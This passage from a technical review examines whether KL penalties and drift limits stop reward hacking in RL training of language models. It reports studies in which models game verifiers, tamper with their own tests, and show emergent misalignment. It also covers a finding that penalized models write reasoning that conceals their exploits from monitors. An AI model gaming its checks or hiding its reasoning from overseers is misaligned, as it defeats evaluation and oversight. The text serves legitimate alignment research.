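The training objective included a KL penalty, but the main experiments did not vary its strength. They varied only the dataset and the feature, and a separate analysis varied the size of the bonus. In theory, the strength of the penalty should matter, as in the earlier case of a judge that scores errors above correct answers. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses praise themselves and that self-praise is unrelated to quality. At the exact optimum, the bonus multiplies the odds of self-praise by exp(0.5/β), where β is the penalty coefficient. Self-praise would then appear in 60% of responses with β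 at 0.1 and in 2.7% with β at 0.5. The stronger penalty would also slow genuine improvement.

Other remedies for rubric hacking change the reward instead of the drift limit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each step so that the policy doesn't train on a fixed rubric.

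## Does it help when tests or programs give the reward?

Many developers no longer penalize drift from the reference policy when a program gives the reward. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes removing this KL penalty as common practice and says that doing so allows freer updates without causing over-optimization or instability. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. The penalty had mixed results with learned judges, and a program is usually harder to exploit than a learned judge.

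But programs can also accept wrong answers. The studies below train policies on tasks where the program has a known gap, and use a separate measure to tell real successes from errors the program accepted. Only some of them vary the limit on drift.

### Answers that fit only the examples

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles about trains. Each prompt describes several trains and their cars and states which trains go east. The model must give a rule that explains this, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the answer to the trains in the prompt and checks the resulting labels. An answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name gets every label right, so the verifier accepts it. To catch such answers, the team renamed all the trains and cars and applied the same answer again. A list of the old names fails this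 second check, which a real rule still passes.

They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each, one with the original verifier and one with the renaming check. With the original verifier, the policy's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept rising while the renaming-check score levelled off, and the two ended about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10. In the other run, the scores stayed almost equal. Only the verifier differed between the runs, so the weakness in the original verifier very probably caused the errors it accepted. The hacked share grew, but the renaming-check score did not fall, so there was no loss of decision quality, which is what this report counts as reward hacking.

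Both runs used the default Olmo 3 settings, which clip each update relative to the sampling policy but include no penalty for distance from the reference policy. The experiment is therefore evidence that clipping was not enough, but it doesn't show what a reference penalty would have done.

The team also tested a range of finished models on 1,000 puzzles each. GPT-5 nano produced 368 accepted errors and GPT-5 produced 4, while the models without RLVR produced none. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR, but three of the eight RLVR set-ups they tested also produced none, and they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Comparing two Olmo models is more informative. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 produced no accepted errors, while Olmo 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, produced 13. That number is small, but it fits the idea that accepted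 errors can build up over a long run with no limit on total drift.

### A test that the policy can change

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the policy must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It returns its solution together with the test, so it can earn the reward either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. A separate check against the original puzzle shows whether the solution is correct.

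The team first trained eight models with GRPO alone. Two learned to tamper, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The team then added supervised fine-tuning on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model. They had kept every example that passed its test, and about 1.2% of these were accepted errors. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never tampered, but several quickly learned to during GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up tampering in 85% of its sampled responses, and its true success rate fell as it tampered more. Tampering stayed rare in some models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

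The cheating also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a monitoring model judged that the Qwen model had cheated in 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 3% before any of this training.

The digit-replacement run described earlier also started from a model that had trained on accepted errors. Countdown-Code tested how much this starting point mattered by removing the accepted errors from the fine-tuning data and repeating the same GRPO run. Tampering stayed near zero, and true success reached about 78%, the highest of any remedy tested.

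Cleaning the fine-tuning data also produces a better reference policy. Khalifa and colleagues did not test limiting drift from either reference policy, and their list of GRPO settings includes no KL coefficient.

### When staying close preserves the errors

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, did vary the strength of a reference penalty, using a model small enough to compute every probability exactly. A network with about 100,000 parameters learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model was correct 44% of the time, and its hacked share averaged 13% across the problems.

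The effect of training depended on how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training without a penalty cut the hacked share to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97%. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, the hacked share averaged 16%, ranging from 2% to 56% across runs, and accuracy averaged 84%. These runs used exact gradients. With GRPO and sampled responses, the hacked share in the second case rose to almost 80%.

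Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the parameters that the problems share. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts "37" on one of 64 problems. Training on that problem makes "37" more likely, but training on the other 63, where the verifier rejects it, makes it less likely, and the combined effect of those 63 can be stronger. If the verifier accepts "37" on every problem, training on the other problems doesn't make it less likely. When the team gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared the wrong answer no longer mattered.

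A strong enough KL penalty keeps the hacked share near the reference policy's, whether training would otherwise raise or lower it. When each wrong answer passed on one problem, a coefficient of 0.3 blocked a useful drop in the hacked share, keeping it at about 13%, and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. The penalty should help only where training would otherwise make the mix of accepted answers worse than the reference policy's.

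When each wrong answer passed on one problem, every run at the three smallest learning rates reduced the hacked share, and every run at the two largest increased it. This suggests that step size can also affect which accepted answers training favours, although a learning rate is not a trust region.

Li and colleagues suggest their result may explain why earlier studies disagree. Some found that a trained model's accepted errors were ones the original model already made, while others, such as Countdown-Code, found that training made such errors far more common. Tampering in Countdown-Code works on every problem, whereas a gap in one program's tests helps only on that program. Li and colleagues have not tested this explanation on language models.

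### Three penalty strengths on coding tasks

A reference penalty is most likely to help against exploits that work on every task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied such exploits in the company's own coding environments. They found that models that learned to use the exploits also behaved badly in unrelated evaluations, a pattern called *emergent misalignment*.

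Outsiders can't use Anthropic's models or training system, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the work with open ones in March 2026, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion on programming-contest problems. The training environment had three deliberate weaknesses, each of which let a wrong program pass. The problems were so hard that the models rarely solved them honestly. In the main experiment, the researchers described the weaknesses in the prompt and told the model not to use them.

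The model earned four points for passing the tests and one for putting its reasoning in the required format. The team trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that usually has no KL penalty, but added a KL penalty against the reference policy with a coefficient of 0, 0.005 or 0.02.

All four models learned to exploit the weaknesses at most of these settings, though one run with the larger Olmo model later stopped doing so. In separate runs with that model, the team tried several prompt styles and penalty coefficients up to 0.1. Lower coefficients led to faster and more consistent exploitation, so the penalty had some effect.

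The team then measured misalignment outside the training tasks. The table gives their published scores for the most misaligned runs in the main experiment. The overall score combines several evaluations. The last two columns show the two that contributed most, each named for the misconduct it tests for.

| Model | KL coefficient | Overall misalignment score | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
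|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0 | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.02 | 4.3% | 2% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 0 | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0 | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |

The smaller Olmo model is the only one listed both with and without a penalty, and its two scores are almost the same. This is weak evidence that the penalty makes no difference, because a list of the most misaligned runs would leave out any in which the penalty lowered the score substantially. Golechha and colleagues also chose one version of each model by hand, just after exploitation peaked, and they seem to have done only one run for each combination of model and coefficient.

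The rates are also uncertain. If the Frame Colleague evaluation used 100 responses, as its whole-number percentages suggest, a rate of 18% has a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 27%. This interval only covers variation between responses from one trained model, and repeating the training could add more variation.

One comparison from the separate runs suggests the opposite. With the same style of prompt, the larger Olmo model scored 8.6% without a penalty and 4.4% with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. These scores were also among the highest in their set, so this comparison has the same weakness.

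Golechha and colleagues also trained models that had learned about the weaknesses from about 70,000 synthetic documents instead of from the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to exploit the tests, with misalignment scores of up to 12.8%, but neither GPT-OSS model did. These runs had no reference penalty, so they provide no evidence about its effect. To get models to discover the exploits, the team had to raise the upper clipping limit and sample more responses per prompt. A tighter limit on each update may therefore delay the discovery of an exploit, but the team made both changes together, so their effects can't be separated.

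### What happened to the written reasoning

The models in these experiments write out their reasoning before they write a program. The team noticed that, with a penalty, this reasoning often described an honest attempt even when the program used an exploit. *Preliminary investigation*, a follow-up published by Golechha, Black and Bloom in June 2026, compared training with and without the penalty on the larger Olmo model, using three random seeds. Models trained with the penalty still learned to exploit the tests, but their reasoning consistently mentioned the exploits less often. In a check with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reasoning often didn't match the program even without a penalty, and almost never matched it with one.

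This could make accepted errors harder to find, because a person or program that monitors the reasoning would see fewer signs of them.

The proposed explanation is that the tests score only the program, while the penalty applies to every token, including the reasoning. If the model can write an exploit without first working it out in its reasoning, mentioning the exploit there earns no extra reward. The penalty then pulls the reasoning back towards what the reference policy would have written, which is an attempt to solve the problem, while the reward keeps the exploit in the program. Measurements of drift fit this explanation, since the reasoning had moved much less from the reference policy when it did not mention the exploit.

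At a coefficient of 0.02, the penalty made up about 2% to 3% of the total loss. It was too weak to stop the exploits, but it still changed text that had little effect on the reward.

Applying the penalty only to the program roughly halved the rate of mismatched reasoning. Something else probably contributes besides pressure on the reasoning, because otherwise this change should have removed nearly all of the effect. Taking half a point off the reward when the reasoning was mismatched worked better. But this also trains the model against the judge that detects the mismatch, and Golechha and colleagues worry that it could make the judge less reliable.

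The researchers describe the work as preliminary and say they would need more experiments to establish the mechanism. The same three simple exploits worked on every problem, so a model could easily memorize them, and exploits that need careful reasoning might not produce the effect. The researchers also don't know whether the leading developers use KL penalties in training.

The follow-up also makes the misalignment scores harder to interpret. Models whose reasoning openly described the exploits had higher scores, so a lower score with a penalty could mean that the model generalized less from exploiting the tests, or that its misalignment was harder to detect.

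### Too weak, or already close enough?

Models learned to exploit the tests both with and without a penalty. Perhaps the penalties were too weak, and a stronger one would have worked. Or perhaps a policy that exploits the tests is so close to the reference policy that any limit loose enough for useful learning also allows the exploits.

The penalties were weak compared with the reward. By the calculation used earlier for learned judges, a gain of one standard deviation offsets about 50 nats of drift at a coefficient of 0.02. Adopting an exploit requires far less drift, since making it almost certain takes 13.8 nats even if the reference policy uses it only once in a million responses.

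We can estimate the coefficient needed to keep an exploit to 10% of responses if it starts at one in 1,000, assuming that only exploits pass the tests and that training reaches the exact optimum.

- When 10% of responses pass, the standard deviation of a pass/fail reward is 0.3, so after GRPO's rescaling a pass is worth 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 more than a failure.
- Going from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds of the exploit by 111, and the natural logarithm of 111 is about 4.7.
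- The coefficient must therefore be about 3.3/4.7 ≈ 0.7.

That is 35 times the largest coefficient in the main experiment. Lower coefficients led to faster exploitation, which also suggests that strength matters, but no run used a value near this one.

Countdown-Code gives some support to the second reading. If the fine-tuned Qwen model tampered as often as its training examples did, about 1.2% of the time, then raising that rate to 85% required a divergence of at least 3.3 nats, which a limit of 6 nats would have allowed. Guaranteeing a tampering rate of at most 10% would require a limit of about 0.13 nats, but that would also limit improvement on honest solutions. If the model could solve a problem 2% of the time, its success rate could rise to only about 12%.

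*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found a conflict of this kind outside language models, using penalties on how far a policy's occupancy measure moves from that of a known safe policy. Across ten random seeds and two kinds of divergence, when the best policy was far from the safe one, there was often no penalty strength that suppressed reward hacking without also suppressing genuine improvement.

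The coding experiments can't show whether the same is true of language models, because the models could almost never solve the problems they were given. Exploiting the tests was therefore nearly the only way to earn more reward, and a stronger penalty might appear to work simply by preventing the model from learning anything.

A better experiment would use problems that the model can learn to solve, and would fix the amount of drift instead of the penalty on it. The trainer would first sample the reference policy many times to estimate how often it already uses the exploits. Separate runs would then have hard limits of, say, 0.1, 0.5, 2, 8 and 50 nats per response, with several seeds for each. A matching set of runs with the weaknesses repaired would measure how much real improvement each limit allows.

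If the penalties were too weak, some of these limits should keep exploits rare while allowing most of the legitimate improvement seen in the repaired environment. If the problem is instead that exploits are too close to the reference policy, they should become common at every limit that allows substantial improvement. Running the experiment from both a contaminated and a cleaned starting model, as in Countdown-Code, would also show how much the result depends on the choice of reference policy.

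## What do the constraints cost, and what do they preserve?

A limit on drift that keeps exploits rare also holds back good responses that the reference policy rarely produces, which helps explain why many developers have dropped the KL penalty. The penalty may still be worth keeping if it stops training from collapsing or preserves abilities the model already had, but these benefits are separate from preventing reward hacking.

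### How a penalty slows discovery

When training starts, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so the penalty doesn't change what the policy samples. Later, the penalty delays learning on problems that take more than one unlikely step.

Consider a problem whose solution requires two unusual choices in a row. The reference policy makes the first choice in 1% of its responses and then makes the second 1% of the time, so it solves the problem once in 10,000 responses. The first choice alone earns partial credit of 0.1. Until the policy finds the full solution, the optimum under the penalty multiplies the odds of the first choice by exp(0.1/β):

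| β | Responses that make the first choice | Average number of responses per solution |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 7% | 1,400 |
| 0.02 | 60% | 170 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 100 |

The penalty delays the solution by keeping its first step rare. Once the policy has found the solution, a reward of 1 makes that solution almost certain even with β at 0.05, so comparing the final optima would miss most of the penalty's effect. The penalty also delays exploits that take several unlikely steps. It does much less to delay an exploit that takes one step or that the prompt describes, like the weaknesses in the coding experiments.

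*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) studied exploration by training GPT-2, a small, early language model, on simple arithmetic. Some errors occurred at what the paper calls *critical tokens*, where the model faces a decision outside the data it first learned from. The paper modifies the KL penalty to encourage exploration at those tokens. It acknowledges that the task is far easier than the usual benchmarks, so the experiment is better evidence of how the penalty limits exploration than of how much it does so in a modern training run.

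### Does the penalty narrow the range of answers?

*Mode collapse* occurs when a policy settles on a few of the many good answers available. *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*, a 2026 conference paper by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, attributes this collapse to the design of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how this can happen. If the reference policy gives two correct answers equally often, and a judge scores one at 1.00 and the other at 0.99, the optimal policy favours the first by a factor of exp(0.01/β). The split is close to even when β is 0.1 and 73% to 27% when β is 0.01. When β is 0.001, the second answer's share falls to about 0.005%. A pass/fail verifier scores both answers the same, so the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's ratio between them, even if that ratio is a hundred to one.

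*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, the optimal policy does too. The paper concludes that the policy can't collapse, but the proof guarantees only that no probability is zero. In the example, a user would still see the second answer only about once in 22,000 responses.

Even equal rewards can lead to narrowing if the network can't represent the ideal policy, which would give every accepted answer in the reference policy's proportions and never give a rejected one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that a network can represent. A broad policy might have an acceptance rate of 95% and be 1 nat from the reference, while a narrow one has an acceptance rate of 99% and is 5 nats away. At β = 0.1, the broad policy has the higher penalized reward, 0.85 against 0.49. The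 narrow policy has the higher penalized reward when β is below 0.01. At β = 0.001, for example, it gets 0.985 against 0.949. The paper describes its conclusion as a qualitative prediction, because whether it applies depends on which policies the network can reach.

Reversing the direction of the penalty helps less as the gap in reward grows. With β at 0.001 and a penalty on KL(reference ‖ policy), the answer scored at 0.99 would keep about 5% of the probability instead of 0.005%. If the gap in reward were 9 instead of 0.01, its share would fall to about 0.006%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) sketches proofs that, for whole problem-solving strategies, the usual penalty also leads to the exponential formula and the reversed one also fails when rewards are excessive. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) considers a mixture, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the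 KL divergences of the policy and the reference policy from their midpoint.

Measurements from training partly support these arguments. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of KL while penalizing KL(policy ‖ reference). Stronger penalties greatly reduced KL(policy ‖ reference), but KL(reference ‖ policy), which grows when the policy stops producing some of the reference's responses, fell much more slowly. The policy therefore seems to have stayed within the range of responses the reference produces while losing some of them. *ARMOR* attributes a drop in performance to the lost reasoning paths. That explanation is plausible but harder to establish than the loss itself.

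The AppWorld experiments, however, suggest that even a very weak penalty can preserve variety for 90 training steps, although the optimal policy under that penalty may have little variety.

The penalty is also unlikely to be the root cause of the narrowing. Without it, nothing in the objective would stop the policy from concentrating on the highest-reward outputs, even if their advantage were tiny. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing expected return, and lists KL constraints between successive policies among the attempted remedies. On this view, maximizing reward causes the narrowing and a weak penalty fails to prevent it, which fits the formula better.

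### Training without a reference penalty

*DAPO* (2025) removes the penalty for distance from the reference policy but still clips each update relative to the sampling policy, with an upper width of 0.28 instead of the common 0.2. *UloRL* (2025), a training recipe for very long responses, also removes the penalty.

The usual reason for removing the KL penalty is to improve performance, and the case is strongest for long reasoning. A model that learns to write thousands of tokens of reasoning has to move far from a reference policy that wrote a paragraph. At 0.02 nats per token, a 5,000-token response is 100 nats from the reference policy. If the trainer subtracts the penalty for the whole response from the reward, a β of 0.02 lowers the reward by 2, which is more than a correct answer adds.

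DAPO's wider clipping range also lets rare responses become common sooner, whether or not they are correct. In the earlier clipping example, the buggy program's probability would exceed one half after 16 batches instead of 22.

Removing the penalty doesn't always work. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training on questions about spatial layout easily collapsed without it. A coefficient of 0.0001, the same as in AppWorld, was enough to prevent this. The paper suggests that its results may differ from those of other projects because of the nature of spatial problems.

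In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, where programs checked the results. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. The instability grew once an episode passed ten turns, and it didn't appear in pilot runs with episodes of fewer than five turns. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe, but runs with it earned less reward overall than runs without it. The paper reports the penalty's effects in one sentence with no figures, so their size is unknown.

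The team set the penalty to zero in its main recipe and instead reduced collapse by using DPPO (which limits drift from the sampling policy), 32 attempts per task, and higher numerical precision in the model's last layer. It also tested saved versions of the model every 100 steps on a separate benchmark and kept the best one, so a collapse late in training did less harm. The nine-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rose from 16.1% to 28.8%.

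The lower reward under the penalty doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. For a later version of the paper, Ivison and colleagues had a language model inspect their original 14,601 tasks. It judged that in 76% of them the verifier was so weak that an agent could pass without finishing the task, and that in another 11% the agent could find the answer or the tests in its files. It found no problem in 8%. These labels may contain errors, but they suggest that some of the reward lost to the penalty could have come from work that the verifiers wrongly accepted. Training with and without the penalty on the original tasks, then scoring both models with the repaired verifiers, would show how much.

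Trainers can also keep the penalty and periodically reset the reference policy, as *Scaling Up RL* did, but they then give up any fixed limit on total drift.

### Old abilities

Training on a new task can make a model worse at things it could already do, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a seven-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

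Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning that performed equally well on the new task. The reinforcement learning models' scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as they improved on the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, every gain came with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even a small gain caused a sharp drop in the old scores.

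To find out what predicts forgetting, the team built a problem small enough to train to completion. A three-layer network first learned to classify pictures of digits and of clothing. It then trained only on the digits, where any even answer counted as correct for an even digit and any odd answer for an odd digit. The team measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure of change explains when fitted with a quadratic curve. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

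| Measure of change during training | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(reference ‖ policy) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(policy ‖ reference) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in the network's weights | 0.34–0.58 |

The 0.96 therefore comes from a tiny image classifier. In the language models, the same kind of curve gave an R² of 0.71, which is still a strong relationship. The team attributes the unexplained variation to noise in estimating drift and accuracy. The best predictor was KL in the opposite direction from the one that penalties usually target, though the usual direction did almost as well.

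### Why sampling from the policy limits drift

The runs drifted little even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training responses, which in reinforcement learning is the policy itself. An update can raise the probability of a response only if the policy already generates it sometimes, and common responses influence the update more than rare ones. In supervised fine-tuning, the responses come from elsewhere, so the model may have to imitate text it would almost never have produced.

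We can calculate the difference in the digit problem. Suppose the network is given a picture of a 4 and answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with 0.05, other even digits with 0.15 and odd digits with 0.2. The closest policy that is always right drops the odd digits and scales up the rest in proportion. Its divergence from the original is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. Supervised training on labels that always say "8" also produces a policy that is always right, but its divergence is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats.

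The closest policy to the reference that passes every time samples from the reference and discards the failures. Its divergence from the reference is −ln(acceptance rate). Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient training converges to the closest policy that the model can represent and that always passes, provided the representable policies form a convex set and some technical conditions hold. Real networks don't satisfy the convexity condition. Training can also take a bad route to the optimum. In Huang and colleagues' example, REINFORCE almost eliminated the best response while average reward rose.

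Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in another way, because it also lowers the probability of wrong responses. Earlier work credited these negative examples for the reduced forgetting. To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues ran four methods on the science questions:

| | Uses only correct responses | Also uses wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes the responses | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
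| Responses come from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

The two methods in the top row forgot less and drifted less at the same accuracy. Negative examples made little difference.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion by varying how recent the training responses were. REINFORCE caused as little forgetting as GRPO, so the exact advantage calculation mattered little. Supervised fine-tuning on responses from the initial policy caused severe forgetting. Forgetting decreased when the policy generated new responses at the start of each epoch (one pass through the data) or when supervised training used responses saved from a reinforcement learning run.

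Distance alone does not easily explain the severe forgetting. If a trainer keeps only the correct responses from the initial policy, those responses follow the distribution of the closest fully accepted policy, so imitating them exactly should cause very little drift. The forgetting may occur because repeated training on a finite set makes the model memorize those responses and overshoot that closest policy. Fresh responses would correct the overshoot because they come from the current policy.

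Lambert explains the contrast between the methods in terms of a target policy instead of the reference policy. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes KL(target ‖ policy), an average over the target's responses, so the model must give some probability to everything in the data. Reinforcement learning minimizes KL(policy ‖ target), an average over the policy's own responses, so the model can concentrate on some of the target's responses and leave out others. The same mode-seeking tendency can narrow the range of answers, and it may help explain why a method can retain old abilities while losing variety on the new task.

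Some developers now use on-policy data for distillation as well as reinforcement learning. According to a set of research notes on *Kimi K3* (2026), an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, its developers used reinforcement learning to train nine expert models for different domains and levels of effort. They then combined the experts through on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own responses and learns from the experts' judgements of them. If Shenfeld and colleagues are right, this should cause less forgetting than imitating responses written by the experts.

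### What the correlation leaves open

Two of the findings make it less likely that drift and forgetting rise together only because both grow with the amount of training. First, changes in the weights and internal activations, which also occur during training, predicted forgetting much less well than drift did. Second, Shenfeld and colleagues intervened on drift directly. For the digit problem, they calculated the labels that the perfectly accurate policy closest to the original network would give. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

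This is good evidence that the choice of target matters, at least in the small network. It is weaker evidence that KL divergence itself is the cause, because labels close to the network's existing answers also require smaller corrections and may cause less disturbance to the features that old tasks use. The team says it has no account of the mechanism, and leaves open whether the relationship holds in the largest models or in reinforcement learning from stale responses.

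The correlation also doesn't show that adding a KL penalty would reduce forgetting further. These runs reached low drift without a penalty, and adding one changes which policies are optimal and can slow learning on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues mention that OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported less forgetting with a penalty, but they didn't test this themselves.

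The terminal agents also kept or improved abilities outside their training tasks without a penalty. The nine-billion-parameter model improved from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified and from 73.3% to 91.1% on AIME problems, using its terminal tools for both. These tests show transfer to related work more than retention of unrelated knowledge.

### Collapse, forgetting and reward hacking

Shenfeld and colleagues note that trainers use KL penalties to stabilize training, prevent reward hacking and, as some have found, reduce forgetting. A run can achieve one of these without the others. The digit-replacement runs, for example, reached almost full reward without collapsing but ended in severe reward hacking. A coding model could likewise learn to store test answers without forgetting any of its general knowledge.

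The evidence for using a penalty is strongest for preventing collapse. A small penalty prevented or softened collapse in AppWorld, in spatial reasoning and in the terminal experiments, although the terminal results suggest that a better step limit and larger groups can provide some of the same benefit. The evidence also suggests that staying close to the starting model helps preserve old abilities, and in the experiments above, sampling from the policy was enough to keep the trained model close.

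The support for low drift as a protection is weakest for reward hacking. Under the theorem in *RL's Razor*, training finds the policy closest to the reference policy among those whose answers the verifier always accepts. A verifier with gaps also accepts some errors, and the trained policy keeps the reference policy's ratio of accepted errors to correct answers, so low drift does little to prevent hacking. In the three-answer example, a quarter of the trained policy's answers are accepted errors.

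The spatial reasoning project also had to treat collapse and reward hacking separately. The penalty dealt with the collapse, but the model sometimes earned reward for a correctly formatted response with an empty reasoning section. The team added a reward for length, which the model then earned in some responses by repeating empty sections.

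## What can be added to a drift limit to protect decision quality?

A drift limit restricts how far a policy moves but doesn't check whether the policy has improved. Trainers can add that check by testing a new policy before keeping it, or by using extra labels to guide each update. The check helps with errors that the verifier misses only if it uses another source of information about correctness, because no method that relies only on the verifier's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses.

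### Testing a policy before keeping it

Research on *safe policy improvement* covers settings where switching to a worse policy would be harmful. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm for which the user sets a minimum return and a confidence level. The algorithm uses one part of the available data to find a promising policy and the rest to calculate a lower bound on that policy's return at the chosen confidence level. If the bound is above the minimum, which can be the old policy's return, the algorithm recommends the new policy. Otherwise it recommends no change. The bound is calculated on separate data because a policy chosen for its results on one dataset usually looks better on that dataset than it really is.

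The old policy generated all the data, so the algorithm reweights each episode by how much more or less likely the new policy makes it. The reweighted data are less informative when the policies differ. As a rule of thumb, n episodes from the old policy give as precise an estimate as n/(1 + χ²) episodes from the new one, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the old. In the earlier example, raising a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 gave a χ² of 9.8, so 1,000 old episodes would be equivalent to about 93 new ones. A tight drift limit therefore makes this test more precise. With a language model, the trainer can sample the new policy directly, and most of the effort goes into labelling the responses.

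Suppose a trainer knows that the old policy answers 40% of prompts correctly. The trainer has people check 400 responses from the new policy, and 188 of them, or 47%, are correct. With 95% confidence,

lower bound = 0.47 − 1.645 · √(0.47 · 0.53 / 400) ≈ 0.43

This bound is above 0.40, so the trainer keeps the new policy. If only 100 responses had been checked and 47 were correct, the bound would be 0.39 and the trainer would keep the old policy.

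Detecting a small improvement takes many labels. If the new policy's true rate is 42%, it needs about 1,650 labels to have an even chance of passing. Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. If twenty updates in a row leave quality unchanged, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, so a trainer who tests every update needs a stricter threshold for each test.

The test can approve a worse policy if the verifier supplies the labels. An update described earlier lowered the share of correct responses from 40% to 38% but raised accepted errors from 5% to 9%, so the acceptance rate rose from 45% to 47%. If the verifier accepts 47% of 400 test responses, the lower bound is about 43%, and the trainer keeps the old policy for lack of evidence. With 10,000 responses, the bound rises to 46%, above the old acceptance rate, and the trainer adopts the worse policy. With 400 correctness labels,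 this update would pass the test less than 1% of the time.

New test prompts solve this problem only if their labels come from a source that misses different errors than the verifier does, such as people who read the programs or tests that the training reward doesn't use. A second learned judge may not be different enough, since judges in an ensemble often make the same errors.

### Keeping old choices where data are scarce

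*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes an algorithm that decides separately for each action in each state whether the policy may change, whereas a test accepts or rejects a whole policy. The algorithm counts how often the data include each action in each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the probability that the old (baseline) policy gave to that action. The new policy can redistribute the remaining probability freely.

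In this invented example, the threshold is 20:

| Action | Baseline probability | Times tried | Successes | SPIBB probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 0.35 | 35 | 21 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 0.05 |

A greedy update would switch entirely to C because it has succeeded every time. SPIBB leaves C at 0.05, since five attempts are too few to judge it, and moves the rest of the probability to B. With high probability, the resulting policy does about as well as the baseline or better, and any possible shortfall shrinks as the threshold rises.

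SPIBB can allow a large change where there is plenty of evidence and none where there is little, whereas a KL limit depends only on the probabilities of the two policies. But SPIBB's counts measure only the amount of evidence, so they can't show whether it is right. If C is a program that stores the test answers, it will pass on every attempt, and SPIBB will adopt it once it appears in the data 20 times.

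Counting also works poorly for text, because a language model rarely visits the same state twice. For a larger control problem, Laroche and colleagues replaced exact counts with estimates based on the distance between states. A version for language models would need a similarity measure that separates a correct program from a nearly identical wrong one.

### Steering updates with audits

Tests and counts determine whether to allow a change. *Projected audit correction*, a method from Moya and colleagues, adjusts the direction of the update itself. The trainer uses correctness labels from audits of accepted responses to estimate which parameter changes would make accepted errors more likely, then adds a correction in the opposite direction.

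The simplest version subtracts a multiple λ of this estimated gradient from the reward gradient. But the probabilities of correct responses and accepted errors depend on the same parameters, so this correction can lower both. The projection is meant to prevent this by removing the part of the correction that points along the reward gradient. For a very small step, the remaining correction doesn't change the acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the acceptance rate is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted error, so any reduction in accepted errors from the projected correction must come with an equal increase in correct responses.

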